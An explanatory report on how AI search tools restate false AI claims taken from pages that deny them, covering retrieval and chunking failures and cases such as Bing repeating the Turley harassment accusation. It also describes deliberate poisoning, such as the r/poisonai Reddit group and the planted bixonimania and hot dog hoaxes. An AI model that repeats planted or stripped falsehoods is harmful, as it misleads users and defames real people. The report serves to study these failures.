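# How AI search systems turn reports of an AI error into evidence for it

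## How a web page about an AI mistake can become a source for it

An AI search tool searches the open web and answers a question in prose, with links to pages it found. Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT with search are well-known examples. A language model writes the answer. It is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Language models sometimes produce false statements. When one does so in public, reporters, bloggers and the people the statement concerned publish pages that repeat the false claim to correct it.

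A second AI system can later retrieve one of those pages and state the claim as fact, using the correction as its source. This happened in March 2023, when Microsoft's Bing repeated a false claim made by Google's chatbot Bard. In this report, a restated error is a false claim that one AI system makes and another states as fact, based on pages reporting the first system's claim.

### Why language models search before they answer

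A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When those numbers do not determine an answer, the model often produces a fluent guess. Hallucination is the usual name for a false statement that a language model produces without support in any source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave dates in July, June and January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

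They explain that birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn, so the share of birthdays a newly trained model gets wrong should be at least the share that appears only once in its training text. If 20% appear once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents two other explanations alongside this one. One is a mathematical argument that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input, and the other is that human raters like answers that agree with them.

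Grounding means tying a model's answer to retrieved documents so that each statement has a source. The standard way to do it goes back to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which joined a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. A retrieval-augmented system, then and now, is a language model that receives search results before it answers. In the 2020 study, human judges compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, with one question in each pair written with retrieval and one without. They rated the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the plain version more factual in 7.1%.

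Another of their experiments shows how closely the system's answers follow its documents. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018 and asked the system who held each one. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy of Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. With the copies swapped, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. The researchers ran the experiment to show a benefit of the design: replacing the documents updates the system without retraining. The same property also lets errors in the documents reach the answers, and the researchers acknowledged that Wikipedia "will probably never be entirely factual".

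*Respecting Temporal-Causal Consistency* (2025) argues for grounding on the basis that retrieved text serves as an external "ground truth" that the model can copy or paraphrase instead of guessing. This works fairly well with an encyclopaedia, because its writers present nearly every sentence as true. But news sites, forums and blogs contain many sentences that report what somebody else said, so a system that copies from them has to track who made each claim.

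### Assertions and reports

Suppose a local newspaper publishes a web page headlined "Chatbot wrongly says the town bridge is closed". The text reads: "Drivers who asked a chatbot about their route this week got a clear answer. The town bridge is closed for repairs until March, and traffic should take the ford road. The council confirms that the bridge is open and plans no repairs."

An assertion is a statement the writer presents as true. By writing "The council confirms that the bridge is open", the newspaper asserts that the council said so, and most readers will assume the newspaper believes the bridge is open too. A report of a claim is a statement that someone said something, and it does not commit the writer to the truth of what they said. The headline is a report, and the words that show whose claim it is ("Chatbot says") are the attribution. The stance is the attitude expressed towards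 the claim, which may be endorsing, doubting, denying or neutral. The headline's stance is denial, expressed only by the word "wrongly".

The headline "Chatbot wrongly says the town bridge is closed" is true. Without "wrongly", it is still true but no longer shows that the chatbot made a mistake. Removing "Chatbot" and "says" as well leaves "the town bridge is closed", which is false, so deleting words is enough to turn the correction into the error. The article's second sentence is even easier to mistake for fact because it doesn't attribute the claim to the chatbot. A human reader infers the attribution from the headline and the previous sentence.

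### From the question to the answer

Retrieval-augmented systems differ in their details but follow the same basic stages. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the process from preparing the documents to producing the answer in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists seven stages for a practical system. Older systems followed a fixed plan, while in recent "agentic" systems the model decides when to search again and when to stop, but the stages are the same in both. Google's AI Overviews, which the company says more than a billion people use, combine a version of its Gemini model with its existing ranking systems.

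When a resident asks whether the town bridge is closed, the system first turns the question into one or more search queries. Google calls its method "query fan-out" and gives the example of a question about a lawn full of weeds, which becomes separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. Some systems also have a model write a hypothetical answer and search with that, on the theory that a useful document looks more like an answer than a question. If the hypothetical answer is "The town bridge is closed for repairs", the system looks for pages that resemble the error. Tang and colleagues note the general risk that the search will match the generated text whether or not the documents support it.

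Ranking comes next, and it is the first step where "wrongly says" can get lost. Search systems score pages in two main ways. Keyword methods, such as the standard BM25, count shared words and give rare words more weight. Dense retrieval turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. Either method should rank the newspaper page near the top for the resident's question, as it should, because the page has the correct answer. But the score measures how closely a page matches the question and doesn't separately measure the page's stance, so a page that denies the closure can rank next to one that announces it.

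In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well retrievers distinguish a text from a version that contradicts it. They took documents that support a claim, had a language model rewrite the supporting passage to support the opposite, and compared each retriever's scores for the two versions. The collection holds about 63,000 such pairs. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. The two dense retrievers did so in 58% and 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some pairs may be flawed, since two people who checked a sample of 120 accepted the contradiction as genuine in 90% and 78% of cases, but the gap between BM25 and the dense retrievers is too wide for that to explain.

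Keyword search handles negation poorly. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test, with two nearly identical documents that differ in a negation. Each of two queries fits only one of the documents, and a ranker passes only if it puts the right document first both times. Random ordering passes 25% of the time, but many systems score lower because a ranker that ignores the negation puts the same document first for both queries and fails. A simple keyword method passed 2% of the time, and most dense retrievers stayed under 23%. BM25's advantage in the other experiment therefore probably comes from the change in wording and has little to do with its meaning.

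Language models did much better when van den Elsen and colleagues used them to reorder a short list of candidates. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini from early 2025, passed 77% of the time, compared with 100% for people. Newer models may well do better, but this kind of reordering is too expensive to use on more than the last few candidates. All these tests concern plain negation ("locked" versus "unlocked"), so they are indirect evidence about phrases like "wrongly says", which deny somebody else's statement.

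The system then needs passages short enough to hand to the model. In many systems, the operator cuts the documents into passages before anyone has asked a question. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into pieces of 100 words. Tang and colleagues write that cutting at a fixed length "severs content mid-thought". *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives the example of a travel company that launched an online booking platform. The cut removed the sentence introducing the platform, and the remaining passage contained praise for "this user-friendly platform" but nothing about what it did.

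In the bridge example, even a careful cut at the end of a sentence can leave a piece that reads, "The town bridge is closed for repairs until March, and traffic should take the ford road." The warning was in the headline, which this piece doesn't include. *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends overlapping pieces and storing headings alongside the text, which would help if the system then shows the heading to the model. A newer technique, late chunking, computes the numbers used to rank each piece only after processing the whole document. That can improve the ranking, but the text of the piece doesn't change, so the word "wrongly" is still missing. Many systems also prune what they retrieve and keep only the sentences that help answer the question. The sentence with the error may be kept because it answers the question very directly. The council's denial does too, and a system that keeps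 both has the information it needs to answer correctly.

At the writing step, the system usually pastes the passages and the question into one prompt, and the model composes its answer from that. The loss can happen here even if the whole article reaches the model, because a short answer has to leave things out. Memon and West (2024), in *Search engines post-ChatGPT*, recorded an example in Google's Search Generative Experience, the forerunner of AI Overviews. In November 2023 they entered the mistyped query "problems with abort". According to the answer, which cited an article in The Texas Tribune, abortion quadrupled a woman's risk of infection. The article had attributed that higher risk to women who continued the pregnancy after their waters had broken early, compared with women who had ended theirs. A search for the benefits of nicotine produced a list of them with a link to an article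 on why smoking is addictive.

Memon and West argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word for this, since the system had a reliable source and lost the context. The distinction matters for restated errors, which also have a source. Memon and West's examples come from a few searches on an experimental product, so they show that a system can reverse a source's meaning when it writes an answer, but not how often this happens.

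The links in an AI answer don't always show where it came from, because the system may find them after it has started writing. Google's *AI features and your website* describes models that identify more supporting pages while the response is still being generated. Tang and colleagues point out that a citation may only supply a source for something the model already had in its parameters, so a correct citation does not prove that the cited passage caused the answer.

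The resident now reads "The bridge is closed", with a link to the newspaper. A cited page supports an answer, in the sense that matters to a reader, if the page, read in full, makes the same claim. The newspaper page does not support the claim that the bridge is closed, because its headline contradicts the answer. A check that compares the answer only with the retrieved passage would still accept the link, because the passage contains the same words.

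### Neighbouring problems

Several other failures can look like this one. In the simplest, an AI search tool repeats a false claim from a web page. If a misinformed blogger writes "The town bridge is closed" and the tool repeats it, the tool has read the page correctly but chosen a bad source. The same is true if the page presents chatbot output as fact. Memon and West reproduce a Google result from January 2024 that drew on an answer by Poe, the chatbot service of the question site Quora. Choosing better sources would help in such cases, but it does little against a restated error, where the source may be an accurate article in an excellent newspaper.

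Satire is an intermediate case. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) describes how Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers as if it were factual. The writer of a hoax story doesn't sincerely claim that it is true, so the AI Overview did lose the writer's stance. But the story contained no phrase like "wrongly says" that a system could have kept.

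In poisoning, someone deliberately publishes pages designed to make a search tool repeat a falsehood. A search tool can also repeat an error from a page that reports it as an error. Whoever wrote that page usually wanted to prevent this, and there is no reason for a spam filter to remove an honest correction.

Shao also discusses "model collapse", the degradation that can follow when developers train new models on the output of old ones. That process requires a new round of training, which changes the model's parameters, but an AI search system can restate an error without any training. The restated error can appear as soon as a search engine has indexed the correction, and it can disappear when the search returns different pages.

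A similar loop existed long before chatbots. An unsourced error enters Wikipedia, a journalist copies it without attribution, and a Wikipedia editor then cites the journalist's article as proof. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this "citogenesis" in 2011. In one well-known case, a student added to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. Newspapers took up the invented name, and Wikipedia later cited one of them for it. Those newspapers stated the error as fact without attributing it, whereas in a restated error the human writers attribute the claim and deny it, and the machine leaves out both the attribution and the denial. In both cases a single origin looks like several, so ten articles about one chatbot's mistake add no evidence for its claim beyond the chatbot's own statement.

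### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of work provide evidence on restated errors, but their results can't be combined into a single rate. Documented cases show that the failure occurs in live products, and they often record the page that the tool cited. They leave out the times a tool handled a correction properly, because nobody has a reason to write about those. People who plant a falsehood on the web know exactly what they published and when, and can check whether it appears in the answers. But their pages mostly present the falsehood as true, so the results show more about how often tools repeat a bad source than about how often they leave out a warning.

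Audits can estimate error rates for public tools by asking them many questions, but outsiders seldom see which passages the model received, so they cannot tell whether an error arose in ranking pages, cutting text or writing the answer. Laboratory tests remove that doubt by giving a model a fixed text and checking its answer. Their failure rates do not apply directly to live search, where an earlier step may have cut the warning from the passage or added another page with the correct answer.

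## Documented cases, 2023 to 2026

In the spring of 2023, journalists twice caught Microsoft's Bing repeating another chatbot's error. In June 2024, Google's AI Overviews repeated one of their own. Each time, the tool relied on a page that had presented the claim as an AI mistake. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 look similar, but none involved such a page.

| Date | False claim | Where it began | Page the AI tool relied on | Restated error? |
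|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Google has shut down Bard | Bard, drawing on a forum joke | News article calling the claim a mistake | Yes |
| April 2023 | A student accused a law professor of harassment | ChatGPT | The professor's published denial | Yes |
| June 2024 | Pizza needs an eighth of a cup of glue | AI Overviews, drawing on a Reddit joke | News coverage of the bad advice | Yes |
| 2025 | Google released a "Perspectives" update | Probably an AI-written blog post | Blogs stating it as fact | No |
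| Late 2025 | No federal agent shot a pastor with a pepper ball | AI-written "fact check" | No second AI tool involved | No |
| June 2026 | Donald Trump died of rabies | Reddit users | Invented news story | No |
| July 2026 | A little-known firm runs six oil storage hubs | Website made with an AI builder | The same website | No |

### Bard's shutdown

Google opened Bard to the public as a preview on 21 March 2023. Juan Buis, who writes user interface text, asked it how long it would take before it was shut down by Google, which has a reputation for closing its own services. Bard answered that it was "already shut down" because of a lack of adoption. It gave the date as 21 March 2023, "after less than six months since its launch", although it had only just launched.

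Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* (2023) traced Bard's claim that it had been shut down to a comment on the forum Hacker News. The commenter had joked that Google would close Bard in a year, and Bard presented the prediction as something that had already happened. The Verge's *Google and Microsoft's chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) mentions that someone had used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the shutdown. The date and reason Bard gave for the shutdown may have come from that coverage, or Bard may have made them up.

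Sean Endicott, who wrote the Windows Central article, marked the claim as false several times. The headline included the words "obvious mistake", his list of key points included the sentence "The chatbot incorrectly said it had already been shut down", and in the body he wrote, "That's obviously not the case". Further down, he quoted Bard's answer in two short paragraphs that contain no denial.

By 7:25 a.m. New York time on 22 March, Endicott had to update the article because Bing had cited it as evidence that Google had shut down Bard. Bing gave that answer when Tom Warren, a senior editor at The Verge, asked it about Bard. Bing's chatbot searched the web before answering, so within about a day the original joke had passed through two AI systems and been corrected once.

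Endicott described what happened next in a Windows Central article the following week, *Google Bard and Bing Chat made it look like I shared fake news* (2023). Bing had linked to his earlier article without showing its headline, and he worried that readers would think he was the source of the falsehood. After about a day, Bing began replying that it could not comment on the subject. Later it answered correctly that Bard was still running and that the error was "due to Bard sourcing information from the web". When Endicott asked for its sources, the first link went to a copy of his article on MSN and the fifth to the original.

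Bing's explanation matches a line in the key points of that article almost word for word, so Bing probably used the same article for both the false answer and the correct one. This suggests that Bing found the page but lost the denial afterwards, either when it selected a passage or when it wrote the answer. A passage containing only Bard's quoted words would have looked like an announcement of the shutdown. But nobody outside Microsoft could see what text the model had received.

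The two answers are also hard to compare because Endicott had added his update before the second, so the page now said twice that the claim was wrong. Other outlets had also covered the story, and Microsoft may have intervened. The Verge saw Bing switch to the correct answer while the article was still being written, but Endicott describes a day or so of false answers. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless different users got different replies. The Verge suggested that the change could mean either that such systems can be fixed or that they are so changeable that nobody can report their mistakes consistently.

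### The accusation against Jonathan Turley

Two weeks later, a restated error damaged a person's reputation. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, was studying who is responsible when chatbots produce false statements. He asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with newspaper quotations. ChatGPT supplied five, three of which appeared to be false.

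ChatGPT claimed that a former student had accused Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, of harassing her on a law school trip to Alaska, and that The Washington Post had reported it on 21 March 2018. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023) says that the newspaper looked for the article and did not find it. ChatGPT also placed Turley at Georgetown University, where he has never taught. Unlike the claim that Bard had been shut down, which came from a joke, this one had no known source, so it was a hallucination in the strict sense.

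Turley responded with a column in USA Today and reprinted it on his blog. In *Defamed by ChatGPT*, he wrote that he had never gone to Alaska with students and that nobody had ever accused him of sexual harassment. One subheading was "AI response created false accusation and manufactured 'facts'". He quoted ChatGPT's answer in full. He also wrote that he had long ago stopped responding to false claims about himself, because repeating an allegation is enough to taint a person.

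The column appeared on a Monday, and over the next two days reporters at the Post gave Volokh's exact prompt to ChatGPT and Bing. The free version of ChatGPT refused to answer. Bing repeated the accusation and cited Turley's column. Will Oremus, one of the reporters, wrote that Bing also cited several "aggregations" of the column, pages on other sites that retold it. The links made the accusation appear to have several sources, although they all traced back to the column in which Turley denied it.

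The Post wrote that coverage of the first error "appears to have led Bing to repeat the error". The column is a much more likely source than a second invention, because Bing's version had the same class trip and year, 2018, as the first. A model that guesses tends to vary such details, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different birthdays for one man. The Post's caution is still reasonable, because Bing ran on GPT-4, a model from the company that makes ChatGPT, and could have invented the accusation again and attached links afterwards. Asking Bing the question before the column came out would have settled this, but nobody had done so.

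The Post's test was also unusually likely to produce the error. Turley had quoted Volokh's prompt in his column almost word for word, so a search for that prompt would closely match the column. The prompt also asked for at least five examples, which pushes a system to use whatever names it has found. Someone who asked Bing whether Turley had faced such an accusation might have received the denial. The Post reported no results for other wordings.

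ChatGPT no longer named Turley in reply to the prompt, and Oremus took this to mean that OpenAI had fixed the problem. The change did not affect Bing, because the accusation was now on the web, in articles denying it. Turley complained that an "AI jury" had now ruled on something that never happened. A Microsoft spokesperson told the Post that the company was taking steps to make its search results safe and accurate, but the Post did not report whether Bing's answer changed.

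### Glue on pizza

Google released AI Overviews to the general public in May 2024. One overview advised mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* traced the advice to a joke a Reddit user had posted eleven years earlier.

Katie Notopoulos, a writer at Business Insider, then made a pizza with glue and ate it. Her article, which Pixel Envy's *Google's A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza* quotes, included the warning "Don't try this at home!" It was a slightly different kind of source from Endicott's article or Turley's column, because Notopoulos had actually put glue in the sauce. A sentence giving the amount was therefore true as a description of what she did, and false only if read as a recommendation, which the warning was meant to prevent.

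In June, a former Google employee named Colin McMillen searched for "how much glue to add to pizza". Google suggested an eighth of a cup and cited Notopoulos, Lopatto reported for The Verge in *Google still recommends glue for your pizza*. Here the same product made the error and repeated it a few weeks later, but the case still belongs with the Bing cases because the second answer relied on coverage of the first.

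Accounts differ on what Google displayed, and the difference affects the explanation. Either an AI Overview or a featured snippet could have shown "an eighth of a cup" in large type at the top of the results. Featured snippets are an older feature that quotes a passage from a web page as a likely answer, without using generative AI.

Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024) reprinted McMillen's screenshot and described it as an AI Overview. Lopatto ran the search again and also got an eighth of a cup, but her caption refers to "the snippet from us", meaning text from The Verge's own website. 9to5Google thought The Verge had seen both an AI Overview and a featured snippet. A day after The Verge's article, neither 9to5Google nor Android Authority could get an AI Overview for the query. Android Authority did get a featured snippet, which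 highlighted "an eighth of a cup" from a recent news article.

These accounts are consistent if Google showed both an AI Overview and a snippet. In that case, the AI Overview cited Business Insider and disappeared within about a day, while at least one snippet from a news site stayed up longer. The evidence for the snippet is a little stronger, since Android Authority saw it directly and The Verge's caption also suggests one, while the evidence for the AI Overview is mainly McMillen's screenshot.

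The snippet shows that a search engine can turn a report into advice without any language model, simply by displaying the passage that best fits the question without the rest of the article. The wording of the query made this more likely. The correct answer is none, but "how much" suggests an amount, so a passage containing "an eighth of a cup" looks like a better answer than a warning does. The AI Overview may have gone wrong in the same way, if Google's systems gave the model a passage without the warning. Or the model may have received the warning and left it out. In the first case, a better model would have helped only if it could identify the advice as absurd without the warning.

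Other tools handled the question well. When Lopatto asked Perplexity, another AI search tool, it advised strongly against glue and explained that the idea came from an old Reddit joke that Google's AI had mistaken for fact. That explanation almost certainly came from coverage of the episode, so Perplexity had evidently found pages like those Google used and kept the attribution. ChatGPT also advised against glue but didn't mention the episode, so it may have relied on general knowledge about glue.

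Lopatto joked that every report of an AI mistake was "training the AI to be wronger", though Google only had to index the new articles. In Fortune's *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, Roytburg (2024) compared the episode to a prank from the 2000s, in which people linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography on so many sites that it became Google's top result for the phrase. Roytburg suggested that more articles about the AI's mistakes would likewise produce more of the same mistakes. The glue case doesn't show that, because the AI Overview seems to have needed only one page that matched an odd question, whereas Google bombing depended on the number of links.

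Fortune's reporters couldn't get an AI Overview about glue either, and guessed that Google had noticed the problem. Google told them that it was still refining when and how AI Overviews appear, and it had already been showing fewer of them since May. The chain about Bard ended with Bing giving the correct answer, but this one ended with Google's AI no longer answering, though people who searched could still see the snippet.

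### Similar incidents from 2025 and 2026

The closest later case comes from search engine optimisation (SEO), the business of helping websites rank higher. In *The AI Slop Loop*, Ray (2026) describes asking Perplexity for the latest SEO news. The answer included a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", supposedly a change to how Google ranks pages. Ray knew that Google had not named such updates in years, and she checked the answer's two sources. Both were posts on SEO agencies' blogs that she judged to be AI-generated. Months later, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were still describing the update, although when she questioned one chatbot further, its replies suggested that the update had never happened.

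Ray's theory is that an AI-written article invented the update and that other sites, which use AI to rewrite whatever they find, copied it. If she is right, an AI error did reach other AI systems through the web. But the blogs stated the update as fact, so Perplexity summarized its sources correctly but relied on bad ones. The case therefore resembles a restated error but isn't one. A reader who opened the links could have told the two cases apart, because Endicott's article contradicted Bing's answer, while the SEO blogs agreed with Perplexity's.

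In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes AI answers above the search results, told users that Vice President JD Vance and Donald Trump were dead. The error began on r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members post absurd stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. A favourite was that Vance had died of rabies. A page under the name WKNA49 then reported that Trump had died of it too, after Vance bit him. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that Search Assist's answer cited the WKNA49 story and an unrelated ABC News report.

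Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* calls WKNA49 an official news channel, but Ferdinand (2026), in *When the Internet Lies to AI*, calls it a fake local news website. Ferdinand's description is more plausible because the story has Robert F. Kennedy Jr. recommending the bite as a source of "superpowers". The page presented the deaths as real, and no AI system had made the claim before it. This was poisoning, like the case of bixonimania, a disease invented to test AI tools. DuckDuckGo fixed the answer and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist.

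Coverage of DuckDuckGo's error could have started a chain of AI systems repeating it. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died of Rabies* (Dellinger, 2026) opens with a deadpan statement that Trump "has passed away after succumbing to a rabies infection", and the next sentence attributes the claim to DuckDuckGo's AI. An AI system that kept only the opening sentence would have a false report of a president's death from an established technology site. No account of the incident mentions a tool that made this mistake.

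Dellinger also lists the models behind Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo's chatbot, including the small, cheap models Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.4 nano. The list doesn't show which model wrote the Search Assist answer, or whether a larger one would have rejected the story.

In July 2026, ProPublica reported on a company website that may have been built with AI. Its reporters found the site while investigating the Texas businessman John Calce, who had registered the company, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. According to the site, the company had more than 850 employees and six storage hubs around the world. The reporters could find no trace of the executives, and the phone numbers also belonged to a baklava caterer and a taxi service, among others. The site's code contained an instruction to request a missing feature "in your next prompt", and the reporters traced the domain to Hostinger, which sells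 an AI website builder.

The company exists on paper, but apparently nothing on the website was true. Google's AI Overview still described the business as genuine. When a reporter searched for an award the site claimed to have won, the AI Overview listed the company among the award's "recent notable recipients". Google replied that there may be no high-quality information for such uncommon searches. Hostinger took the site down after ProPublica asked about it. Calce's refinery company had no connection to the site, according to its lawyer.

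ProPublica's case is also only similar, because the website contained no denial, but the AI Overview did drop an attribution. It stated a company's boast about winning an award as fact. "The company says it won" would have shown readers that the claim rested on the company's own word, which is weak evidence for an award. Bing did much the same with Bard's claim, but it also omitted the denial in Endicott's article.

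In Kyle Kingsbury's case, by contrast, an AI-written page denied something that had happened. On the blog aphyr, Kingsbury describes looking for reports about a pastor whom a federal agent had shot in the head with a pepper ball, a projectile filled with irritant, during a protest near Chicago in 2025. The second search result was a "fact check" from the website Factually that called the claim unsupported. Another Factually page said that no credible reporting identified such a pastor. Fox News had published an article on 8 October about a video of the shooting, and an official at the Department of Homeland Security had posted about it.

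According to Kingsbury, Factually uses a language model to turn a user's question into search queries, runs up to three searches, and has two language models write a verdict from the top nine pages. In this case, the search missed the relevant reports. The text did include the caveat that the claim lacked support in "the available materials supplied for review", but a reader could easily overlook that phrase.

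Kingsbury's account involves only one AI system, so it describes at most the first half of a chain. It also shows a problem with training search tools to give extra weight to pages that label a claim false. That rule would have helped with Bard and Turley, but it would also favour Factually's denial of a real shooting. A tool that shortened Factually's verdict could make it worse by dropping the words about the available materials, because a failed search could then be mistaken for a finding that the shooting never happened.

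### Which cases come to light

Part of the explanation for all three confirmed cases is that hardly anyone publishes an article to say that a product is still running, that a professor has not harassed a student in Alaska, or that pizza needs no glue. The only pages that closely match a question about such a claim are therefore often the ones about the AI's mistake. Google calls subjects with little information on the web "data voids". An AI error can create a question that nobody had asked before, and coverage of the error then supplies the only pages on it.

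Publicity about an error also leads people to ask the question that produced it. Lopatto conceded that asking how much glue to put on pizza was unusual, but thought it less unusual after weeks of jokes about it. However, McMillen and the Post already knew about the original errors when McMillen searched and the Post reran Volokh's prompt, so their results don't indicate how often someone with an ordinary question would have encountered those errors.

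Journalists were also unusually well placed to notice these three cases, and they could publish what they saw. Bing cited Endicott's own article. ChatGPT had invented a Washington Post article, which gave the Post a reason to investigate, and The Verge found text from its own site in Google's answer. If an AI search tool repeated a false claim about a plumber from a correction in a local paper, the plumber might never see the answer and would have trouble interesting a newspaper in it. There are probably more cases than reporters have found, but their number can't be estimated from these three.

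The evidence also disappears quickly. The glue answer lasted about a day after The Verge's article, and Bing's answer about Bard changed while journalists were writing about it. Once an answer changes, outsiders have only screenshots, and Google said in 2024 that many viral screenshots of AI Overviews were fake. The Post and The Verge ran the searches themselves, which made their reports much stronger.

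To calculate a rate, researchers would first have to choose a set of AI errors that the press had covered, without knowing how the tools would respond. They would then have to ask several tools about each error, in different words and on different days, and count the correct answers too. Perplexity's good answer about glue is on record only because Lopatto wanted a comparison with Google.

All three confirmed cases date from 2023 and 2024, and the systems have changed a great deal since then. The lack of a later example here could mean that newer tools are better at recognising a correction, or that editors lost interest in a story they had already run. The 2026 incidents do not show which explanation is right, because the tools relied on pages that presented the falsehood as true and contained no correction.

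## Falsehoods planted to test live systems

Three experiments each planted a falsehood on the web to test live AI tools: an invented eye disease, hot dog contest and piece of space engineering. Unlike the journalists who tested Bing on Jonathan Turley, people who plant a claim can check beforehand that no AI tool repeats it.

Most of the planted pages stated the falsehood as true, but the experiments are still relevant to restated errors. At least one of the papers about the eye disease said plainly that it was made up. Press coverage later revealed all three hoaxes, which put pages denying the claims on the web.

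### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly makes the eyes sore and discolours the eyelids. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she wanted to show her students how text from the web ends up in language models.

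Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in Nature in April 2026. The team published its blog posts on 15 March 2024, and chatbots were describing the condition from 13 April. The team then posted two preprints, which are papers other scientists have not yet reviewed, on 26 April and 6 May. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

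The preprints were full of jokes. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means roughly "lying loser", and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Osmanovic Thunström recalls that the methods section included the sentence "This entire paper is made up". The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that the chatbots picked up the papers despite such obvious clues. But the first answers came 13 days before the first preprint, when the chatbots could have found only the blog posts, so those answers don't show that the chatbots missed the clues in the preprints.

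| Date of the answer | Pages about bixonimania on the web | Can it show that a chatbot ignored the disclaimer? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 25 April 2024 | Blog posts | No |
| 26 April to 5 May 2024 | Blog posts and the first preprint | Only if the first preprint had the disclaimer |
| 6 May to 26 November 2024 | Blog posts and both preprints | Yes, if the answer relied on a preprint |
| 27 November 2024 to 29 March 2026 | The same, plus a journal article | Yes, if the answer relied on a preprint and not on the article |
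| From 30 March 2026 | Also a retraction and then news coverage | Only with the same proof, and the coverage may have affected the answer |

The second row is uncertain because accounts differ on whether both preprints had the disclaimer. NDTV says "the papers" had it, while Smithsonian magazine says "at least one" of them did. The second preprint is more likely to have had it, because NDTV also quotes a line about "fifty made-up individuals", and that preprint described a trial with fifty participants. Smithsonian magazine gives no exact date for ChatGPT's April 2024 answers, so they could belong to either of the first two rows.

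An answer could cite the second preprint even if the model had not read the disclaimer. *Bixonimania*, the preprint supposedly written by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), has an abstract that opens like ordinary medical research. It introduces bixonimania as "a recently identified dermatological condition" and then describes the trial. A system that splits documents into passages could give the model this opening without the methods section.

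The answers from 13 April do show that a few blog posts were enough to get the disease into chatbots, although Osmanovic Thunström had expected them to be too few to have any effect. She had designed the experiment around Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use as training text. But 29 days is a very short time for a blog post to enter an archive, go through training and reach a released product. The chatbots more likely found the posts by searching, in which case the experiment tested their search more than their training.

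In November 2024 the false disease also reached a medical journal, Cureus. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, a real complaint. They cited one of the preprints and mentioned bixonimania as an emerging condition, repeating the hoax as fact without its disclaimer or jokes. Smithsonian magazine takes the citation as a sign that the researchers hadn't read the preprint. NDTV suspects that such references come from AI tools. If so, the article was a step in a chain from one AI system to another, but a hurried person with a search engine could have made the same mistake.

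Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. This is plausible, since the article gave them a peer-reviewed source without any jokes in it, but the chatbots had accepted the disease before the article existed. Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, about a week before Nature's report. Stokel-Walker found that the chatbots' answers in 2026 still changed within days and with the wording of the question, so a single answer from that period is weak evidence of what the same chatbot would have told someone else.

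### The hot dog ranking

Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, described a much smaller experiment in February 2026. He spent about 20 minutes writing a page for his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship in South Dakota that doesn't exist. Within a day, Google's AI Overviews, the Gemini app and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, did not repeat it.

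Claude may have found the page and rejected it as unreliable, or its search may not have returned the page at all. Only the first would be evidence of better judgement. The other systems sometimes mentioned that the ranking might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying it was not satire, and the answers seemed to become more serious for a while.

This was an informal observation without a comparison page, but it points to an effect the bixonimania experiment could not isolate. The systems seem to have responded to what the page said about its own sincerity and accepted it as true. If a model takes such statements at face value, an honest disclaimer that reaches it could help, but a hoaxer can also mislead it with a false assurance.

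### The Cactus Gravity Protocol

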